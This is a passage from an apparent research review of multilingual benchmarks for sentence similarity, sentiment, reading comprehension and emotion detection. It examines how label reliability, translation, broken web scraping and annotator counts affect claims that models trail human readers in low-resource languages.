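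The team's complaint about the Russian labels suggests that the gold labels measure something different from what the annotator judged. In some Russian pairs, one text reports a piece of news and the other adds background. In the team's example, one text says that a company has announced earnings, and the other also gives the amount and the reasons. The gold label puts such pairs at the top of the scale, but the annotator gave them a 2 or a 3, and the team considers him correct. He is correct if the question is whether the texts mean the same thing, but the gold label is correct if the question is whether they cover the same story. This mismatch may partly explain the low human score in Russian, and it could also have lowered the Arabic annotator's score.

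The number of original ratings per pair also differs by language. The organisers report 5,189 ratings for 2,036 English pairs, or about 2.5 per pair, but only 572 ratings for 572 Arabic pairs. Each Arabic gold label is therefore one person's opinion, and the human score of 67.5 measures how well a second person agreed with it. Russian also had about one rating per pair. Averaging several ratings removes some of the noise, which may partly explain why people scored higher on the English news pairs than on the Arabic or Russian ones. Agreement between raters can't be measured on pairs with a single rating, so the alpha of 0.77 comes almost entirely from other languages.

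Models of that period could learn to reproduce the Arabic ratings fairly well. *HFL at SemEval-2022 Task 8* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning system, which reached a Pearson correlation of 79.4 on the 298 Arabic test pairs. The team trained XLM-RoBERTa, an existing multilingual model, on the contest's own ratings, including those for 274 Arabic pairs. They doubled the number of Arabic pairs by translating the articles into English and back.

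The system's 79.4 is not comparable with the person's 67.5, because it comes from 298 pairs instead of 30, it is a Pearson rather than a Spearman correlation, and the system was trained on ratings from the same project. But the score still shows that a model could predict most of the variation in rankings that a gap in cultural knowledge was supposed to make unpredictable.

The Russian result is perhaps more informative, because the contest supplied no Russian pairs for training. Xu and colleagues translated 401 English pairs into Russian and kept the English ratings. Their system scored 78.5 on real Russian news without learning from Russian raters.

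### Web pages that did not download properly

Copyright prevented the organisers from handing out the articles, so they gave contestants a program that downloaded each page and extracted the text. Singh and colleagues, whose system came second, found that the program returned only the site's banner for every Arabic article from one website, Ahewar. The original raters had followed links to the real pages.

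The fault affected 25 of the 298 Arabic test pairs. When the team excluded these pairs, the system's Pearson correlation in Arabic rose from 0.69 to 0.84, moving Arabic from second-lowest to fourth-highest among the language combinations. The system converts each article to a vector separately, as the embedding models in the five-language comparison do. Comparing vectors can therefore work well on Arabic news, at least after training on rated pairs.

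If the benchmark's copy of the data has the same fault, two or three of the 30 Arabic pairs in the comparison would probably be affected. If both articles in a pair came out as the same banner, any embedding model would treat them as a perfect match. The annotator would have seen the banners too, but he could have recognised them as banners and guessed. If a model ranked 30 pairs perfectly except for putting the least similar pair first, its Spearman correlation would fall from 1 to 0.81. If it put the two least similar pairs first, the correlation would fall to 0.63.

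El Assadi and colleagues found similar problems in the Russian news pairs, including cut-off articles, page numbers, advertisements and lists of related stories. They recommend replacing the Russian part of the dataset. They also list it among the tests with low agreement, although they had only one annotator and so could not measure agreement. They report no such check of the Arabic part. They therefore treat two parts of the same collection unevenly, blaming the data in Russian, where the person lost to the best model, and crediting cultural knowledge in Arabic, where he won.

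A larger and cleaner Arabic test should be possible. *A Multilingual Similarity Dataset for News Article Frame* (Chen, Samory and colleagues, 2024) extends the contest's collection to 26,555 pairs, including 1,725 in Arabic.

### Where the sentiment texts come from

The sentiment items in different languages come from unrelated sources. Mollanorozy and colleagues took the Arabic, English, Norwegian and Russian texts from an online repository and kept only those with a positive or negative label. The repository accompanies *Evaluating morphological typology in zero-shot cross-lingual transfer* (Martínez-García, Badia and Barnes, 2021), a study of how well models trained on a task in one language perform in another. Martínez-García and colleagues found no central collection of comparable sentiment data, so they combined whatever they could find.

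Their Arabic texts come from a 2013 corpus and a 2015 collection of tweets, and their Norwegian texts from a dataset published in 2020. The study does not cover English or Russian, so it gives no origin for those texts, but El Assadi and colleagues describe the Russian ones as news articles. Comparing Arabic with Russian therefore partly means comparing tweets with news. The same problem affects the contrast between the English and Arabic results.

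Martínez-García and colleagues tested whether differences in subject and genre affected their results. They translated 1,000 sentences from each dataset into English and measured how easily a classifier could distinguish each pair of datasets. XLM-RoBERTa did slightly worse when the training and test datasets were easy to distinguish (a correlation of −0.27), and another model, multilingual BERT, showed no clear effect. This is somewhat reassuring about applying a model trained on one dataset to another, but it does not show whether the Arabic texts are easier for a person to classify than the English ones.

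They used macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight, because many of the sentiment datasets contain far more of one class than the other. The five-language comparison uses accuracy, and a reader or model can score well on accuracy by favouring the more common class, without reading closely.

Another problem is that many of the Russian texts come from press releases that are neither positive nor negative, and annotators had no neutral option. One reports that the savings in a pension fund were about 6.41 trillion tenge, the currency of Kazakhstan. Labelling it positive or negative means guessing the convention the original labellers followed, and knowing Russian culture would help little. The annotator still matched 37 of 40 labels, so he either met few such texts or guessed the convention well. The generative models' scores ranged from 64.0 to 92.5 in Russian, compared with 85.5 to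 95.0 in Arabic, as one would expect if they classified neutral texts differently.

In English, the two annotators disagreed on 15 of the 40 texts, giving the kappa of 0.24. The labels may still be fine, although the team generally reads low agreement as a sign of poor labels. Those 15 disagreements limited the pair's average accuracy to 81%, even with perfect gold labels. The nine generative models matched between 93% and 100% of the labels without a classifier trained on the dataset. Unless the models had memorised the answers, the labels must be fairly consistent, and the annotators' score of 77.5 reflects unclear instructions or careless reading. A better human baseline in English would make people's advantage in the other languages look less unusual.

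### What survives of the cultural explanation

The best-supported finding is that the embedding models were worse than one reader at judging Arabic sentiment, by a margin that is probably not due to chance. Developers of embedding models have good reason to investigate this gap. But generative models came close to that reader or equalled him on the same texts, so the result does not support the claim that closing the gap requires something beyond more training data.

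On Arabic similarity, the reader did better than all 22 embedding and generative models. His lead over GPT-5 is only about 0.6 standard errors by the Fisher calculation, so a second sample of 30 pairs could easily reverse it. A lack of cultural knowledge may still explain some of the models' mistakes. Finding out would require asking Arabic readers what a person needed to know to judge those pairs correctly.

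## Similarity and comprehension tests in more languages

The largest human lead in the five-language comparison came from one reader and 30 pairs of Arabic articles. Researchers have run much larger tests, some in hundreds of languages, but most have no human baseline. The main exception is a study of reading comprehension in 12 languages, in which people and models answered the same questions.

### Similarity scores in 13 languages

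Ranasinghe and colleagues built MUSTS, a similarity benchmark for 13 languages, when none of the similarity datasets in MTEB covered a low-resource language. They accepted a dataset only if its annotators had followed the usual guidelines for similarity, and a machine-translated one only if people had corrected the translation. They tested more than 25 methods, and the table gives Spearman correlations for five of them in seven of the languages.

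| Method | English | Spanish | Arabic | Korean | Serbian | Sinhala | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| LaBSE | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted without examples | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| infoXLM, trained on labelled pairs | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

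SFR-Embedding-2_R and NV-Embed-v2, two embedding models built from large language models, were among the top six of their kind on the MTEB leaderboard in December 2024. In the ten better-resourced languages, these two scored between 0.77 and 0.90, and the other four mostly scored above 0.7. In Sinhala and Tamil, all six scored between 0.12 and 0.40. LaBSE, an older encoder that places sentences from 109 languages in one shared vector space, scored lower than SFR-Embedding-2_R in every better-resourced language but reached 0.50 in Sinhala and 0.55 in Tamil. Ranasinghe and colleagues also count Serbian as low-resource, but SFR-Embedding-2_R did nearly as well there as in English.

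The Sinhala and Tamil tests have only 100 pairs each, which is enough to establish only the larger of these differences. By Fisher's transformation, SFR-Embedding-2_R's fall from English to Tamil is about nine standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. LaBSE's lead in Tamil over the best of the six newer models is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The bottom row of the table matters most for the cultural explanation, because it shows that a fairly small amount of labelled data removed most of the deficit in Sinhala and Tamil. Before infoXLM had any training on similarity, averaging its word vectors gave scores of only 0.20 in Sinhala and 0.32 in Tamil. After the team trained it on about 47,000 labelled pairs from all 13 languages, including 5,000 in Sinhala and 2,500 in Tamil, it scored 0.83 and 0.85. Two other multilingual models trained the same way scored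 between 0.81 and 0.84 in the two languages.

Some of that gain may come from learning the annotators' habits rather than from a better grasp of Tamil. The Sinhala and Tamil sets both draw on SICK, an English collection, so the Sinhala training data could include some of the same pairs as the Tamil test. People produced both sets by correcting machine translations from English, so the sentences probably contain little that only a Tamil or Sinhala speaker would know. A lack of cultural knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the untrained models' low scores.

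The results provide little evidence about the strongest generative models. The team had only one graphics card, with 48 gigabytes of memory, so they prompted just two generative models, both of about 8 billion parameters, and they note that larger ones may behave differently. The prompted models were also inconsistent. Llama's score in Tamil fell from 0.55 to 0.31 when the prompt included five rated Tamil examples, although similar examples raised its score in Sinhala from 0.40 to 0.49. No one measured how well people do on these pairs, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.85 in Tamil is better or worse than a typical Tamil speaker's.

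### What translation does to a test

Machine translation is an inexpensive way to extend an English test to another language, but it can make the gold labels wrong. If two English sentences differ only because one mentions a boat and the other a ship, a translation program may use the same word for both. The translated sentences are then identical but are still labeled as different. A model that correctly gives them the top similarity score then loses points. Translation programs also tend to make more mistakes in low-resource languages, which have less text, so wrong labels are likely to be more common there. The resulting low scores can be mistaken for a weakness of the model.

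Translation can also make a test too easy. Translated sentences keep the topics and often the phrasing of the English originals, and they contain few local idioms. Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) expanded MTEB to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages in *MMTEB*, and left machine-translated datasets out of their main multilingual ranking. They kept human translations, some of which reuse the English labels, and they warn that this may favour models trained on English or on translated text.

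A recent comparison suggests that the choice of test can affect how models rank. In *A Comparative Evaluation of BERT-Based and LLM-Based Models for Indic Sentence Similarity*, Gunjal, Khemnar and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate 1,500 English sentence pairs into ten South Asian languages and kept the English scores. They tested 13 models on these pairs and on 1,692 Marathi pairs that people had rated in Marathi. Every model scored higher on the native Marathi pairs, and the models' ranking changed. Bhasha-Embed-v0, an embedding model aimed mainly at Hindi and English, came sixth on translated Marathi with a Pearson correlation of 0.76. On native Marathi it came second with 0.90, almost level with the top model, IndicSBERT. A developer who used the translated test to choose a model for Marathi would probably have passed over Bhasha-Embed-v0.

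EmbeddingGemma was the best of the models built from large language models on the native Marathi pairs. IndicSBERT led it by 0.08 on translated Marathi but only 0.03 on native Marathi. Gunjal and colleagues do not attribute these changes to translation alone, because the two tests contain different sentences rated by different annotators.

### Relatedness and unreliable labels

Mixing relatedness with similarity, as MTEB does with its Polish and Finnish datasets, can also make one language look harder than another. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) lists the two as separate task types.

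Scores can differ a lot between languages even when annotators in every language judge relatedness by the same procedure. In *SemEval-2024 Task 1*, Ousidhoum, Muhammad and colleagues (2024) ran a contest on the SemRel datasets and supplied training data in nine languages. For each of these languages, the table gives the best contestant's Spearman correlation, the split-half reliability of the gold labels, and the score of a simple method that counts shared words.

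| Language | Reliability of labels | Shared words | Best contestant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Amharic | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Telugu | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| English | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Hausa | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Spanish | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

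The scores closely follow the reliability of the labels, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 across the nine languages. They do not follow the amount of text available in each language, since Amharic ranked second and Spanish second from last. A researcher who saw only the scores in the last column might conclude that models understand Amharic better than Spanish, when the Spanish annotators may just have agreed less with one another.

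Unreliable labels lower the score that even a perfect system could get. If r is the correlation between two halves of the ratings, the reliability of the full set is roughly 2r/(1 + r), and the highest correlation a system could reach is roughly the square root of that. This limit is about 0.88 in Algerian Arabic and 0.99 in Marathi. Dividing each language's best score by its limit gives 0.77 for Algerian Arabic and 0.92 for Marathi, so noise in the test labels accounts for about a third of the gap between the two languages' best scores. The training labels in Algerian Arabic are just as noisy, which may account for some of the rest.

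The shared-words method measures how much the tests themselves differ. It doubles the number of words that two sentences share and divides by their combined length, so two five-word sentences with three words in common score 6/10. It uses no knowledge of any language, yet its correlation with the gold labels was 0.31 in Hausa and 0.70 in Telugu. Ousidhoum and colleagues let native speakers decide how to select sentence pairs in each language, and some selections evidently made word overlap a better predictor of the labels than other selections did.

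They also trained LaBSE on English ratings alone and tested it in the other languages. In Amharic it scored 0.84, almost the same as the 0.85 it scored after training on Amharic ratings. In Moroccan Arabic, training on about 900 local pairs raised the score from 0.40 to 0.77. This could be because the model needs to learn something about the dialect that it can't learn from English ratings, or because the material is unusual, since all the Moroccan pairs are news headlines selected because they share words.

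### Newer embedding models

Two large embedding models from 2023 and 2024 did badly on similarity in Indian languages. On the only similarity dataset in the Indian section of MMTEB, e5-mistral-7b-instruct scored 23.0 and GritLM-7B scored 27.2, while LaBSE scored 52.8 and the much smaller multilingual-e5-small scored 40.8. Enevoldsen and colleagues think the likely reason is the underlying models' pre-training text. Both large models are built on Mistral 7B, which was trained mostly on English, while the larger multilingual-e5 models are built on XLM-R, which was designed for 100 languages.

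More recent models seem to have caught up with LaBSE, at least in Tamil. Gunjal and colleagues tested five built from large language models: two versions each of Qwen3-Embedding and Microsoft's Harrier, and Google's EmbeddingGemma. Four beat LaBSE's Pearson correlation of 0.72 on translated Tamil, though the best, the smaller Harrier model, reached only 0.76. On the Tamil pairs in MUSTS, LaBSE had beaten all six of the leading models of 2024. The two tests are not directly comparable, but both include LaBSE.

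IndicSBERT did better than any of the newer models, scoring 0.85 in Tamil and at least 0.84 in each of the ten languages. Its developers trained an older multilingual model on examples of similarity and logical inference in Indian languages. This fits the MUSTS result that suitable labelled data can improve performance more than a newer or larger model does. Embedding models much larger than those Gunjal and colleagues tested do well in Hindi, which has more text than most Indian languages. In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026), the models that rank high most consistently for Hindi similarity all have about 8 billion parameters.

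A model can raise its average multilingual score without getting better at judging similarity. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a successor to EmbeddingGemma that improves on multilingual text mainly because it is better at classification and finding translations of a sentence.

In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) found a way to test similarity in more than 275 languages without ratings. They take an English sentence and its translation, then make a small change to the English that alters its meaning. For example, they change "The doctor believes the treatment works" to say that the doctor doesn't believe it. The model passes if it places the translation closer to the original English than to the altered version, so a model that guessed would pass half the time. Other changes swap who did what to whom, or replace a word with its opposite or a more general one, such as "penguin"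 with "bird".

No model got every item right, and negation was the easiest change to detect. All the models were fairly small, with fewer than 600 million parameters. LaBSE and an instruction-trained version of multilingual-e5 scored at or near the top. Average scores for a language rose with its share of CC-100, a large web collection used to train several of the underlying models. The Spearman correlation was 0.77 on one set of texts and 0.73 on another. Michail and colleagues built these items so that the right answer depends on a change in literal meaning that is the same in every language. The models therefore did worse in languages with little web text even when readers from different cultures would agree on the answer.

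### People and models on the same questions

*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on questions that need no cultural knowledge. In one item, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The sentences use common words and names instead of pronouns, but the reader has to keep track of who did what to whom. The grammar determines the right answer, so there are no annotators whose habits a model could learn.

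Linguists adapted 40 such items from English into 11 other languages, each working in their native language. In every language, 40 native speakers answered each question three times, with the repeats mixed in among the other questions. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 each answered the same questions 40 times. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers, with languages ordered by the models' average.

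| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Italian | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Catalan | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Dutch | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| English | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Chinese | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
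| Arabic | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Greek | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Japanese | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

People scored between 0.94 and 0.98 in every language, while the models ranged from 0.51 to 0.94. The difference between model and human scores was significant in all but two of the 36 comparisons, GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. No model scored highest in English.

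In Japanese, the models did little better than chance on the yes/no questions, although people scored higher than in any other language. The items are about Mary deceiving Lucy, not Japanese customs, so a lack of cultural knowledge is not an obvious explanation. A large human lead in one language is therefore not enough to show that models lack cultural knowledge, even when the human baseline is much better than one reader's score.

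Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 often got the same question wrong every time, so their mistakes were not mainly random. Moskvina and colleagues measured how often a person or model answered all three repetitions of a question correctly, or all three incorrectly. By this measure, Grok-3 was more consistent than people in nine of the languages and DeepSeek-V3 in seven.

The team also tested whether accuracy could be predicted from a language's number of speakers, whether its script is based on the Latin alphabet, and how far its vocabulary is from that of English and Spanish. Distance from Spanish was the strongest consistent predictor. Each additional standard deviation of distance reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 45% for GPT-4o and about a third for Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3. Closeness to English went with slightly higher accuracy in Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 but lower accuracy in GPT-4o. Having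 more speakers helped mainly in languages with non-Latin scripts.

The very small p-values make these results look stronger than they are. The analysis covers thousands of answers but only 12 languages, and only five of those have non-Latin scripts. The team also chose Spanish as a reference point after seeing that the models did best in it, so it is less surprising that closeness to Spanish predicts success. They suggest that the way models split words into pieces may favour Romance languages, but they did not test this.

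GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024 and Grok-3 from early 2025, and developers have since replaced all three. The instructions also asked for one-word answers, so the models could not work through the sentences in writing. Newer models might close much of the gap, but finding out would require testing them on the same items.

### The same articles in 18 languages

da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, tested five newer models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model read an article and answered questions about it. The questions and answers were always in English, and only the language of the article changed. This removes two common problems with comparisons between languages, namely that the questions differ in difficulty and that a model may understand a text but write poorly in its language.

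The 150 articles come from the online library of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators often work in or near communities that speak the language. Besides English and Portuguese, the study covers 16 languages, most of which have far less text, such as Samoan, Aymara and Fon, a language of West Africa. On the harder questions, the average score was 0.456 with English articles and 0.078 (about 17%) lower in the 16 languages. All five models scored lower in these languages than in English, and the drop ranged from 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest score in English.

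Most of that drop also appears in Portuguese, where the average was 0.395. Beyond the Portuguese drop, the 16 languages lost only another 0.016 on average. The way the study scores answers may explain why even Portuguese did so much worse than English. The measure, Token-F1, combines the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference answer (P) with the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the answer (R):

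F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "to comfort grieving parents" and the model writes "to console grieving parents", the score is 0.75 because only three of the four words match, although the meaning is the same. A model that reads the article in English can reuse its wording, which the reference answer is likely to share, while a model that reads it in Portuguese has to choose its own English words. Some of the drop therefore probably comes from wording, so the comparison with Portuguese is a better guide to how much understanding the models lost.

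On that comparison, Ayacucho Quechua was 0.059 below Portuguese, Aymara 0.048 and Fon 0.043, while Swahili was 0.016 above it. Drops from English tended to be larger in languages with fewer resources (a Spearman correlation of −0.59 with resource class), but the study found no conclusive link between the size of the drop and how finely a tokeniser splits a language's words.

These figures may understate the problem in the weakest languages, because models can answer many of the questions without reading the article. In a small check with 36 questions, four of the models scored an average of 0.285 with no article. Adding the article raised the score by 0.147 in English and 0.087 in Portuguese, but by only 0.006 in Fon. The models' score in Fon looks respectable even though they got almost nothing from the articles.

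People took part in the study only as judges. Native English speakers compared pairs of answers that the same model had given after reading versions in different languages, without knowing which version each answer came from. In 138 clear decisions, they preferred the answer from the better-resourced language 61.6% of the time. This suggests that wording does not fully explain the gap between languages. But da Silva and Eicher did not ask Fon or Samoan speakers to answer the questions, so the study does not compare models with people.

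### Kazakh and Mongolian

Averaging over several models can exaggerate the difference between languages. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian, with human translations of each question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness using an answer sheet. The models averaged 90.7% in English, 76.9% in Kazakh and 74.0% in Mongolian.

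| Models | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained mainly on English, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 75.3 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 4.7 |

More than half of the average drop comes from Aya Expanse, a model designed for many languages. It often answered in Kyrgyz when asked in Kazakh, and answers in the wrong language earned no marks for fluency. Without Aya Expanse, the average drop from English shrinks from 13.8 points to about 6 in Kazakh and from 16.7 to about 8 in Mongolian. The five models trained mainly on English lost only 4 to 5 points.

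Beibitkhan also asked the models to translate each question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. This raised the scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian, so they could use English to supply some of the knowledge they appeared to lack in those languages. The five models trained mainly on English did slightly worse when they translated through English.

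No people answered the questions, so the study has no human baseline. Ten of the questions were about Kazakh culture and ten about Mongolian culture. If models lacked the cultural knowledge, they should have failed these questions in English too, so separate scores for these questions could have provided some evidence on the cultural explanation. Beibitkhan does not report those scores.

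## Sentiment tests in more languages

Sentiment and emotion tests now cover dozens of languages, and native speakers supplied many of the gold labels. As with similarity, few of the tests include a measure of how well a new reader would do on the same items, but some include figures on annotator agreement that allow a rough estimate. By that estimate, trained models fall well short of people in Moroccan Arabic and Xitsonga but come close to them in Hausa and Igbo.

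### Tweets in 14 African languages

*AfriSenti* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 110,000 tweets in 14 African languages, which native speakers labelled positive, negative or neutral. In 11 of the languages, three people labelled each tweet and the majority answer became the gold label. The team dropped tweets on which all three disagreed. In Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, two people labelled each tweet and a more experienced third person decided the final label.

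The team measured agreement with a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one in three, however common each class is. Hausa's kappa of 0.66 therefore means two annotators gave the same label to about 77% of tweets (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.66). The table shows the other kappas converted in the same way. The last column gives the best score among seven models the team trained on labelled tweets in each language.

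| Language | Kappa | Two annotators agree | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.66 | 77% | 80.7 |
| Yorùbá | 0.65 | 77% | 74.1 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 0.62 | 75% | 58.3 |
| Igbo | 0.61 | 74% | 79.5 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.60 | 73% | 68.7 |
| Twi | 0.51 | 67% | 65.2 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 0.50 | 67% | 71.6 |
| Xitsonga | 0.50 | 67% | 53.8 |
| Amharic | 0.47 | 65% | 61.8 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.43 | 62% | 70.6 |
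| Algerian Arabic | 0.41 | 61% | 69.5 |

A new annotator would probably match the gold label more often than two annotators match each other, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes. If every Hausa tweet were equally hard, and mistakes were spread evenly over the two other labels, a new annotator would score about 86%. If some tweets are obvious and others are close to guesswork, the score would be nearer 77%. The best Hausa model scores 80.7, which is between these estimates, so it is unclear whether it trails people. The same is true in Igbo, Mozambican Portuguese, Kinyarwanda and Algerian Arabic.

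The two Arabic dialects illustrate why a model's score against gold labels cannot by itself establish that it trails people. A score of 69.5 in Algerian Arabic looks mediocre, but a new Algerian reader might score only between 61% and 71%. In Moroccan Arabic the best model is 16 points below the rate at which two annotators agree, so Moroccan readers would almost certainly beat it. Xitsonga has a similar shortfall of 13 points. (The comparison is rough, partly because the paper describes the models' scores as accuracy in one place and F1 in another.)

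Xitsonga had only 805 training tweets, and none of the seven models had been pre-trained on the language. Moroccan Arabic had 5,584, but people write it in both Arabic and Latin letters. The best model for Moroccan Arabic was XLM-T, an adaptation of XLM-R with extra pre-training on Twitter posts. It scored 58.3, compared with 50.9 for the version of XLM-R of similar size. Extra training helped even more in Kinyarwanda, where the large version of XLM-R scored 55.7 and AfroXLMR, an adaptation of it with further training on African languages, scored 70.6.

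Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, reached a related conclusion with much older methods. They found no significant difference between the best types of classifier, and the quality and size of the labelled training data mattered much more than which of these was used.

### Generative models on the same tweets

Generative models can label a text without training on labelled examples, which makes them attractive for languages with few such examples. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (2024), Rathje, Mirea and colleagues tested whether the model behind ChatGPT could measure psychological qualities of texts in several languages.

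*AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 models that their developers have since replaced, both averaged 62.6 on the African tweets. A version of AfroXLMR with further training on social media text averaged 56.9. GPT-4o's lead shrinks from 5.8 points to about 2 without Oromo and Tigrinya, the two languages that have no training tweets.

The averages also obscure large differences between languages. In Igbo the trained model scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o (79.8 to 67.8), but in Amharic it scored 18 points lower (57.2 to 75.6). These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. AfroXLMR scored only 28.3 in Swahili in this study but more than 60 in the 2023 one, so the scoring methods evidently differed.

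Embedding models seem to vary even more between languages. According to *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025), Google's gemini-embedding-001 scored 75.0 on the Hausa tweets but 41.3 on the Yorùbá ones. The Yorùbá annotators agreed with one another almost exactly as often as the Hausa annotators did, so noisier labels probably don't explain the lower Yorùbá score.

### Emotions in 28 languages

For *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages and asked fluent speakers what emotions most people would think the writer or speaker felt. Annotators could choose any number of six emotions and rated the intensity of each from 0 to 3. Most texts had three to five annotators, but Tatar texts had two and English texts had up to 30.

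An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators chose it and the average intensity is above 0.5. If five people rate the anger in a text at 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.6, so anger becomes part of the gold label even though three of the five saw none. A new reader who also sees none gets the item wrong. With three annotators, an emotion needs a majority. The standard for a right answer therefore depends on how many people labelled the text, which varies by language.

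To check the labels, the team repeatedly split the annotations in half and found that both halves gave the same intensity class more than 60% of the time. The team then gave five open models eight examples each and scored them by macro F1. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest average, 49.7. It scored 79.7 in Hindi but 25.0 in Yorùbá and 20.4 in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique.

Models usually did better with instructions in English than with instructions in the language of the text, and the improvement was large for Hausa, Marathi and Emakhuwa. Some errors in those languages may therefore come from misunderstanding the instructions rather than the text.

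Contestants did much better when they could train their systems. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used these datasets and added four languages. The most successful team, Pai, combined the answers of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and three smaller models, and came first in 20 of the 28 languages that had training data. The table gives the best macro F1 score, from 0 to 1, in ten languages. The last column shows results when contestants could train only on labelled texts in other languages.

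| Language | Source of texts | Annotators per text | Best score | Best without training in the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Written for the dataset | 4–5 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| Russian | Social media | 3–10 | 0.901 | 0.906 |
| Tatar | Social media | 2 | 0.846 | 0.789 |
| English | Social media | 5–30 | 0.823 | 0.797 |
| Chinese | Social media | 5 | 0.709 | 0.689 |
| Algerian Arabic | A translated novel | 4–9 | 0.669 | 0.588 |
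| Mozambican Portuguese | News, social media | 3 | 0.548 | 0.555 |
| Yorùbá | News | 3 | 0.461 | 0.360 |
| Swahili | News, social media | 3 | 0.386 | 0.381 |
| Emakhuwa | News, social media | 3 | 0.325 | 0.210 |

Muhammad and colleagues stress that systems did better in high-resource languages such as English and Russian than in low-resource ones such as Swahili and Emakhuwa. But Tatar had a higher score than English despite having far less text, and so did Marathi, at 0.884. The kind of text probably explains much of this. The Hindi and Marathi annotators made up sentences that expressed an emotion about a given topic, such as family, which should be easier to classify than news headlines. Most of the Hindi and Marathi sentences have only one emotion in the gold label, as does every Tatar text.

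Emakhuwa allows a better comparison because the organisers translated its texts from the Mozambican Portuguese set and had the translations checked. They report the same reliability for both sets, which suggests that the labels carried over too. But the best score fell from 0.548 in Portuguese to 0.325 in Emakhuwa. Both sets contain the same Mozambican stories and posts, so a lack of knowledge about Mozambique would have lowered the Portuguese score as well. The translation may have weakened some of the emotion, but the most likely reason for the drop is that the systems processed Emakhuwa poorly.

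Neither study includes a human baseline, but the BRIGHTER team released every annotator's individual answers, so other researchers could estimate one without recruiting anybody. They would leave out one annotator, work out the gold labels from the rest, and score that annotator against those labels. This would work best in languages with at least five annotators per text, because removing one of three changes the labels a great deal.

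### Ratings in nine languages

A contest in 2026 replaced classes with ratings. Yu, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 3*, asked systems to rate the feeling towards something mentioned in a text, such as the food in a restaurant review. Valence runs from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), and arousal runs from 1 (sluggish) to 9 (excited). Five native speakers rated each item, and the gold ratings are averages. The main measure is the typical distance between the predicted and gold ratings:

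error = √( (1/N) Σ [(Vₚ − V_g)² + (Aₚ − A_g)²] )

Here N is the number of items, V is valence, A is arousal, and p and g mark the predicted and gold ratings. A system that is always off by 1 on both scales has an error of √2, or about 1.41.

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DimABSA*, describe the reviews and company reports used in one half of the contest. They measure how far each annotator was from the average of all five, separately for valence and arousal. Combining the two by the same formula gives a rough figure for a typical annotator to compare with the systems' errors, where lower is better.

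| Texts | Typical annotator | Best system | Kimi K2 Thinking, given one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| English restaurant reviews | 2.43 | 1.10 | 2.15 |
| English laptop reviews | 2.76 | 1.24 | 2.19 |
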